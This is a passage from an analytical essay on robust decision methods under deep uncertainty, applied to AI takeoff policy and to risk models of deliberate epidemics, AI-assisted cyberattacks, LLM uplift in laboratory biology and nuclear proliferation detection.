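Analysts often compare policies by their *regret*. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine economics and climate, defines regret as the difference between the best result possible in a given future and the result of the chosen policy. Under the *min-max regret* rule, the decision-maker picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In 2012 Iverson applied the rule to climate policy, treating the climate's sensitivity, the damage from warming and the weight given to environmental goals as uncertain.

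The table below is an illustration for AI takeoff, with invented costs in arbitrary units. Regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | No explosion | Explosion with warning | Explosion without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 (0) | 60 (45) | 100 (20) | 45 |
| Prepare, and pause if there is a warning | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 90 (10) | 10 |
| Slow research now | 30 (30) | 25 (10) | 80 (0) | 30 |

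Preparing is the policy with the smallest regret. A government that instead chose the policy with the least bad worst case would slow research now, because of a future in which every policy does badly. The review similarly describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative.

Officials may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability p of an explosion. If an explosion would always come with a warning, the expected loss is 60p from carrying on and 5 + 10p from preparing. Preparing has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 10 per cent, so an official who puts p at 20 per cent and one who puts it at 80 per cent could both support it.

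This result depends on the invented costs. If slowing research now reduced the cost of an unexpected explosion to 40 instead of 80, slowing would have the smallest maximum regret. The government would therefore need to know how much an early slowdown would help if there were no warning, but Tadepalli's model doesn't include costs or damage.

Adding an option that min-max regret rejects can also change which of the other options it selects. Suppose we add a ban on AI research, which costs 90 in the first two futures and 20 in the third. The ban has the highest maximum regret, 90, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the maximum regret of preparing to 70 and that of slowing research to 60, so the rule now selects slowing research. This is a good reason to use regret to look for weaknesses in a policy rather than to choose one.

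### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap* method starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before each policy fails. The policy that tolerates the largest error is the most robust. Like min-max regret, this method requires no probabilities.

Tadepalli calculates that a regulator could rule out an explosion in his model by keeping the efficiency ratio at or below 1, which would require reducing it by about 6 per cent at the baseline. An info-gap analysis shows that this minimal reduction leaves no margin for error, as it would fail if efficiency were growing even slightly faster than the estimate of 0.92. If regulators instead cut efficiency growth by 30 per cent and research input grew at its baseline rate, there would be no explosion as long as efficiency growth without the cut was below 0.86 / 0.7 ≈ 1.23, about a third above the estimate.

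The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this is the wrong test when uncertainty is severe. The best estimate may then be little more than a guess, and the method starts there and moves outwards until the policy first fails. A policy can therefore look robust because it works near a poor guess, even if it fails across most of the plausible range. He also regards the method as a version of the old worst-case rule, applied near the estimate.

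The takeoff example supports his objection. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth extends to more than twice the baseline, well beyond the one-third error that the policy tolerates. If the best estimate had been 1.17, the most heavily weighted of his four values, the same policy would have tolerated an error of only 5 per cent. The margin is still useful to somebody who has a separate idea of how wrong such estimates tend to be, but their decision then depends mostly on that idea.

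### Futures that the model does not contain

All these methods examine a policy only in futures the model can produce. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes how easily people treat simulation results as facts about the world. In "model-land" the equations are correct by definition, so the share of runs in which something happens is its probability. Thompson and Smith argue that treating that share as a real-world probability amounts to judging that the model's structure is perfect.

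One of their examples is the models that many central banks and academic economists used before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. These models had no financial sector, so a banking collapse could not happen in any run. Similarly, all 200,000 of Tadepalli's draws hold computing and the number of human researchers fixed, so none of them includes a blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips.

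Thompson and Smith see two ways out of model-land. In *weather-like* tasks, people use the same model for hundreds of forecasts and can compare them with what happened. In *climate-like* tasks there may be only one forecast, as when physicists calculated whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Experts then have to judge how far to trust the model and state its limits openly. For example, 90 per cent of the IPCC's climate model results for global temperature in 2100 fell within a given range, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of doing so.

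Forecasting takeoff is a climate-like task. Suppose we thought there was a one-third chance that Tadepalli's model omits something decisive, and had no idea whether growth would explode if it does. Even if 49 per cent were a fair probability when the model omits nothing decisive, the overall chance of an explosion could be anywhere from 33 to 66 per cent. The IPCC's experts could base their correction on long experience of comparing climate models with measurements. Nobody has comparable experience with takeoff models, so any figure for the correction is a guess.

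Thompson and Smith also reject using a misleading forecast just because it is the best available. Lifland defended the *AI 2027* timelines model partly on the grounds that it was the best available. Tadepalli has the more modest aim of mainly finding out what to measure next, but even that answer depends on his model's structure. If a shortage of computing for experiments holds research back, measuring how much AI costs to run will reveal little about whether growth will explode, and the experiments with computing budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed would be more informative. The weapons laboratories' sensitivity studies were also weakened by their dependence on model structure.

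### Uses in AI policy

So far, people have recommended these methods for AI policy more often than they have used them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators face deep uncertainty and should be able to act early and adjust quickly as conditions change. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, suggests building software that would test AI policies in tens of thousands of futures. Its author had not seen anyone do this for AI governance. The proposal acknowledges that if several think tanks adapted the same model, they could all be wrong in the same way.

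Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) come closest to turning the approach into a plan in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction. They want governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and they want independent researchers to run transparent sensitivity analyses of influential takeoff models. They also propose triggers for reconsidering plans that assume advanced AI will arrive slowly, including AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

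Both triggers measure capability in Tadepalli's sense. In 37 per cent of his draws, capability grew fast enough for an explosion but efficiency did not, so a government could see both triggers met and still not face an explosion. It could better judge whether it faced one by also tracking how much computing power AI needs for a fixed research task.

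## Catastrophic misuse: epidemic and cyberattack risk models

People planning an attack can study the defences and change their plans, whereas smoke from a burning city rises the same way whether or not anyone has published a model of it. Modellers can use well-tested theory to work out how an infection spreads once it has started, but no theory predicts who would start it or when. The probability of an attack can also depend on the policy the model is supposed to evaluate.

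Suppose an attacker can choose between two methods, one with a 10 per cent chance of success and the other with 8 per cent. If a defender halves the success rate of the better method, the attacker can switch to the other, so the risk falls to 8 per cent rather than 5.

### Smallpox models that favoured different policies

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials had to decide how they would respond to a deliberate release of smallpox, a disease that vaccination campaigns had eradicated in the 1970s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)'s interim plan was *traced vaccination*, in which health workers isolate patients, then find and vaccinate the patients' contacts. The alternative was *mass vaccination* of the whole population.

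Modellers used standard epidemic theory, in which the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a share s of the population is still susceptible and people mix freely, each patient infects about R₀ × s others, and the outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1.

In *Emergency response to a smallpox attack*, Kaplan, Craft and Wein (2002) applied the theory to a large American city and argued for mass vaccination. Their model had 10 million people who mixed freely, and a limited number of vaccinators. Tracing has to be fast in this model, because the vaccine works only if given soon after infection and health workers don't start looking for a patient's contacts until they have found the patient. With perfect tracing, mass vaccination was better whenever R₀ exceeded 2. Figures in Kaplan's later lecture slides, *Vaccination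 Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)*, imply about 110,000 deaths with tracing alone, about 5,000 if officials switched to mass vaccination after two generations of cases, and about 560 with mass vaccination from the start.

*Containing bioterrorist smallpox* (Halloran, Longini and colleagues, 2002) simulated an outbreak that began with one to five cases in a community of 2,000 people, with households, neighbourhoods and schools. When no one had earlier immunity, tracing and vaccinating contacts led to about twice as many deaths as mass vaccination. Tracing did better if older adults still had some protection from childhood vaccination. In every scenario, it prevented more cases per dose than mass vaccination.

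Halloran and colleagues attributed the disagreement to how people mix. If people mix freely, a patient has contacts all over the city who will be hard for health workers to find, whereas most contacts in a structured community are relatives, neighbours and classmates. Kaplan tested this explanation by putting their inputs into his own free-mixing model. The table shows deaths per 1,000 people when 80 per cent of the relevant group receives the vaccine.

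| Vaccination starts after | Mass, Halloran's model | Mass, Kaplan's model | Traced, Halloran's model | Traced, Kaplan's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st case | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| 15th case | 9.4 | 6.4 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| 25th case | 13.7 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 33.9 |

The two models differ by at most a factor of about two, so free mixing can't explain why tracing looked 200 times worse than mass vaccination in one study and twice as bad in the other. Kaplan attributes the difference to population size. Tracing moves at the pace of the epidemic, so deaths grow with the number of people who can catch the disease. Mass vaccination takes about ten days regardless of the number of cases, so deaths depend mainly on how many people were infected at the start. His original results fit this explanation. With tracing, about 11 people per 1,000 died in the city of 10 million, similar to the rate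 in the small community. With mass vaccination, the city's death rate was only about 0.06 per 1,000.

Kaplan was defending his own model, and another of his comparisons gives less support to the idea that mixing hardly matters. Joshua Epstein and colleagues at the Brookings Institution had simulated two small towns with 800 people in all. With the same inputs, 6 per cent of the population died in their model and 0.6 per cent in Kaplan's. A structured model of a whole city might therefore disagree with a free-mixing one, and Halloran and colleagues had called for larger structured models.

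Existing immunity could also change which policy is better. If R₀ is 3 and 40 per cent of people are already immune, each patient infects about 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 others. This is below Kaplan's threshold of 2, so tracing can be the better policy if few people are infected at the start. The studies also emphasised different outcomes. Tracing prevents more cases per dose because it uses so little vaccine, but mass vaccination can result in fewer total deaths.

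### Agreeing on the assumptions

Data from real outbreaks could not settle the value of R₀ for smallpox. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, lists estimates from other studies that range from 3 to 6.9. It warns against using any single value because the spread varied so much with circumstances. Other researchers tried four sets of starting assumptions about R₀, with central values from 1.8 to 15.4, and mass vaccination came out best in their model every time. Models with other structures gave different answers, but a policy-maker who saw only that analysis might have thought the case for mass vaccination was settled.

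Some of the disagreement came from differences in interpretation. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* (McKenzie, 2004) describes meetings at which modellers found that they had read the same medical literature differently on when a patient becomes infectious, and that they disagreed about what "ring" vaccination, another name for the tracing policy, meant in practice. The history of eradication did not resolve the disagreement. Supporters of tracing said that it had needed relatively few vaccinations, but Kaplan calculates that campaigns vaccinated from about 500 people per case in Somalia to 5,700 in Brazil.

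A government working group then gave three teams the same scenarios and ranges of parameters. According to McKenzie, their results broadly agreed that prompt and thorough tracing should be effective. In 2006 Medical Xpress' *Mass vaccination unnecessary in the event of a large bioterrorist US smallpox attack* reported the same conclusion from a study led by Ira Longini, one of Halloran's co-authors. The agreement suggests that the earlier dispute was mostly about assumptions rather than epidemic theory. It is weak evidence that tracing would work, because the teams had agreed beforehand on the assumptions, including how quickly health workers would recognise cases and find contacts.

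Modellers can build a policy's success into their inputs. *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) used parameters estimated from past outbreaks. Kaplan objects that it set R, the number of people each patient infects, at 0.1 under ring vaccination, regardless of the size of the attack or the number of vaccinators. Deaths in the model are roughly proportional to 1/(1 − R), so even a perfect policy, with R at 0, would result in only 10 per cent fewer deaths than ring vaccination, and the model could hardly favour any other policy.

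The attackers' choices are harder still to model. Kaplan estimates that vaccinating the whole city in advance would kill about ten people, so it saves lives on average only if the probability of an attack, multiplied by the deaths it would cause, exceeds ten. The probability has to exceed only 9 in 100,000 if officials would rely on tracing after an attack, but 1.8 per cent if they would vaccinate everyone after an attack. He also argues that visible preparation makes an attack less likely, in which case the probability depends on the policy, and historical outbreaks can't be used to estimate the size of that effect.

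### What happened to a pandemic model

During COVID-19, epidemic modellers could compare their results with a real epidemic, which the smallpox modellers could not do. Imperial College London's CovidSim simulates individual people who meet in homes, schools and workplaces, and it influenced British policy in March 2020. A 2021 sensitivity study tested how much its forecasts depended on its inputs.

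The program has 940 input parameters, but many, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 forecasts. With help from the program's developers, the researchers chose 60 to examine and found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of them. They then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. As a percentage of the average, the uncertainty in predicted deaths was about three times the uncertainty in the inputs in one scenario and twice in the other. In the scenario with stricter controls, the average forecast was almost double the figure from a single run with the standard values, and some low-probability runs gave five or six times as many deaths.

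Three inputs accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variance, as measured by their first-order Sobol indices: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before patients isolate. The last two describe how people and institutions respond to the disease, which laboratory studies of the virus cannot establish.

Even this wide range of forecasts did not include the number of deaths Britain recorded. The simulated epidemic started too slowly, probably because the real one had begun earlier than the modellers assumed. This was an error in the scenario, so varying the other inputs could not correct it. Imperial College had not claimed to predict the number of deaths over the following months, and its main conclusion, that Britain would need several measures at once, didn't require an accurate prediction. The comparison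 is still discouraging for models of a deliberate attack, where the starting conditions are even less certain and nobody will have early data to correct them.

### Breaking an AI-enabled attack into steps

Current models of AI misuse mostly estimate how much AI would increase an attacker's chances. They break an attack into steps, give each one a probability of success, and ask how much AI raises it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the research organisation SaferAI, applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its numbers come from several sources:

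| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| Risk with little or no use of AI | Data on past attacks, case studies and expert review |
| Ability of an AI model | Indicators such as benchmark scores |
| What that ability implies for the attack | Nine experts, and language models that imitate such estimates |
| Overall risk | Calculation that combines the estimates |

Benchmarks measure only what an AI model can do in a test. People, or language models in their place, have to judge how a higher score changes an attacker's chance of success. The nine experts did this in a *Delphi study*, in which participants give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. One expert checked the language models' estimates for implausible values, but this check could miss estimates that were plausible and still wrong.

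Breaking an attack into steps makes the assumptions visible and lets people dispute them one at a time, but the estimates for each step are hard to combine. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a success rate of 50 per cent. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of the time. But suppose half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the whole attack succeeds about 30 per cent of the time, because the skilled attackers tend to get through every step. Multiplying accurate estimates for the five steps as if they were independent could therefore give a total that is about ten times too low.

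AI might also change who attempts an attack and whom they target. If defenders use AI too, records of past attacks become a worse guide to the baseline. Cyberattacks are common enough that modellers can compare some of their forecasts with later incidents, but forecasts of deliberate epidemics are much harder to check.

### Asking experts about epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual probability at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if large language models (LLMs) reached several capabilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

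It would take a very long time to find out whether the annual risk is closer to 0.3 per cent or 1.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97 per cent at the lower figure and about 86 per cent at the higher one. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.13 to 1.

The conditional estimate also depends on the untested assumption that an AI model that passes a written test would make a person much better at practical work.

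### Testing one step in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested that step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They call their study the largest public randomised trial of how LLMs affect novices' laboratory work in this area. Earlier studies of hands-on work had at most ten participants or were short. The team preregistered its design and had independent judges decide who succeeded.

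The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks, all the materials and very few instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was how many participants completed three core tasks related to reconstructing a virus.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 5.2 per cent of the group with LLMs succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without them. The difference, 4 people out of 77 compared with 5 out of 76, was not statistically significant. From these counts, we calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of LLMs on the success rate, from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. In relative terms, the results are compatible with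 LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

So the trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the LLMs of mid-2025, but it can't show that there was no benefit. It is also weak evidence about later AI models, which may give better advice or need less skill to use. We can't apply the result to trained biologists either, who might gain less because they already know most of what an LLM could tell them, or more because they can recognise good advice and act on it. The trial also left out other obstacles that a real attacker would face, since participants were given their materials and didn't need to hide their work. As in the ignition campaign, testing one component can't show how the components combine.

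The trial also tested the experts. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them.

| Median prediction of success | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| *Result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The virologists know the most about the work but overestimated the novices the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. Still, misuse models rely on specialists for this kind of estimate, and here most respondents expected LLMs to help more than they did.

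The result hardly changed the forecasts of a catastrophe. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 of them didn't change their estimate. That may be reasonable, because the forecast includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases and concerns a year when much newer AI will be available. They said their median forecast would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with LLMs and 5 per cent without. Repeating the trial with newer AI models would show whether they produce that result, but estimating the risk of an outbreak from success in the laboratory would still require judgement.

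### A simulation that depends on its detection floor

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, simulate a contest between governments that might build nuclear weapons in secret and the inspectors who try to catch them. One index represents the technology that helps with concealment, and another the technology that helps with detection. Let G be the first index minus the second. The chance that an attempt goes undetected is

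(1 − π₀) / (1 + e^(−0.4G))

where π₀ is the *detection floor*, the chance of discovery that remains however far ahead the concealment technology gets. Allison and Herzog set it at 10 per cent. The formula works almost like a switch. If detection leads by 10 points, about 2 per cent of attempts escape notice, and if concealment leads by 10 points, about 88 per cent do.

The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. In the last two columns, governments try more often once concealment has a large lead.

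| Progress in AI | Ordinary detection | Much better detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Much better detection, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detectors achieve little if AI progress is transformative, unless governments also restrict the technology or reduce the incentive to build weapons. In the model, concealment overtakes detection after about 1.1 years, and nearly every later attempt has only the minimum 10 per cent chance of being detected. With 0.05 attempts a year over the remaining 8.9 years, this gives the figure of 0.40 (0.05 × 0.9 × 8.9 ≈ 0.40). The much better detectors in the second column delay the overtaking by only a few months and do not raise the minimum. If they also raised it to 50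 per cent, the second figure would be about 0.22 instead of 0.39, and the investment would look much more worthwhile. This minimum cannot be estimated from data, because nobody knows how many secret programmes have gone undetected.

The article makes inconsistent claims about how much the floor matters. It says that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the scenarios with the fastest progress, but by the formula, that change multiplies every result by 0.85/0.90, a reduction of about 6 per cent. It also says that lowering the floor from 25 to 5 per cent raises the risk by about a quarter, which does fit the formula.

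The assumption about how governments respond matters more, raising the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.40 to 1.44 in the transformative scenario with ordinary detection. Allison and Herzog chose the size of this response because it seemed plausible, not because of any precedent, and they offer the model as a way to organise thinking rather than as a forecast. They derived the basic rate of 0.05 attempts a year by assuming that each of about ten technically capable countries had a 0.5 per cent annual chance of starting a secret programme. They then checked this rate against the programmes that inspectors and intelligence agencies have uncovered since 1991, but that record can't include attempts that stayed hidden, which are the ones the model is meant to count.
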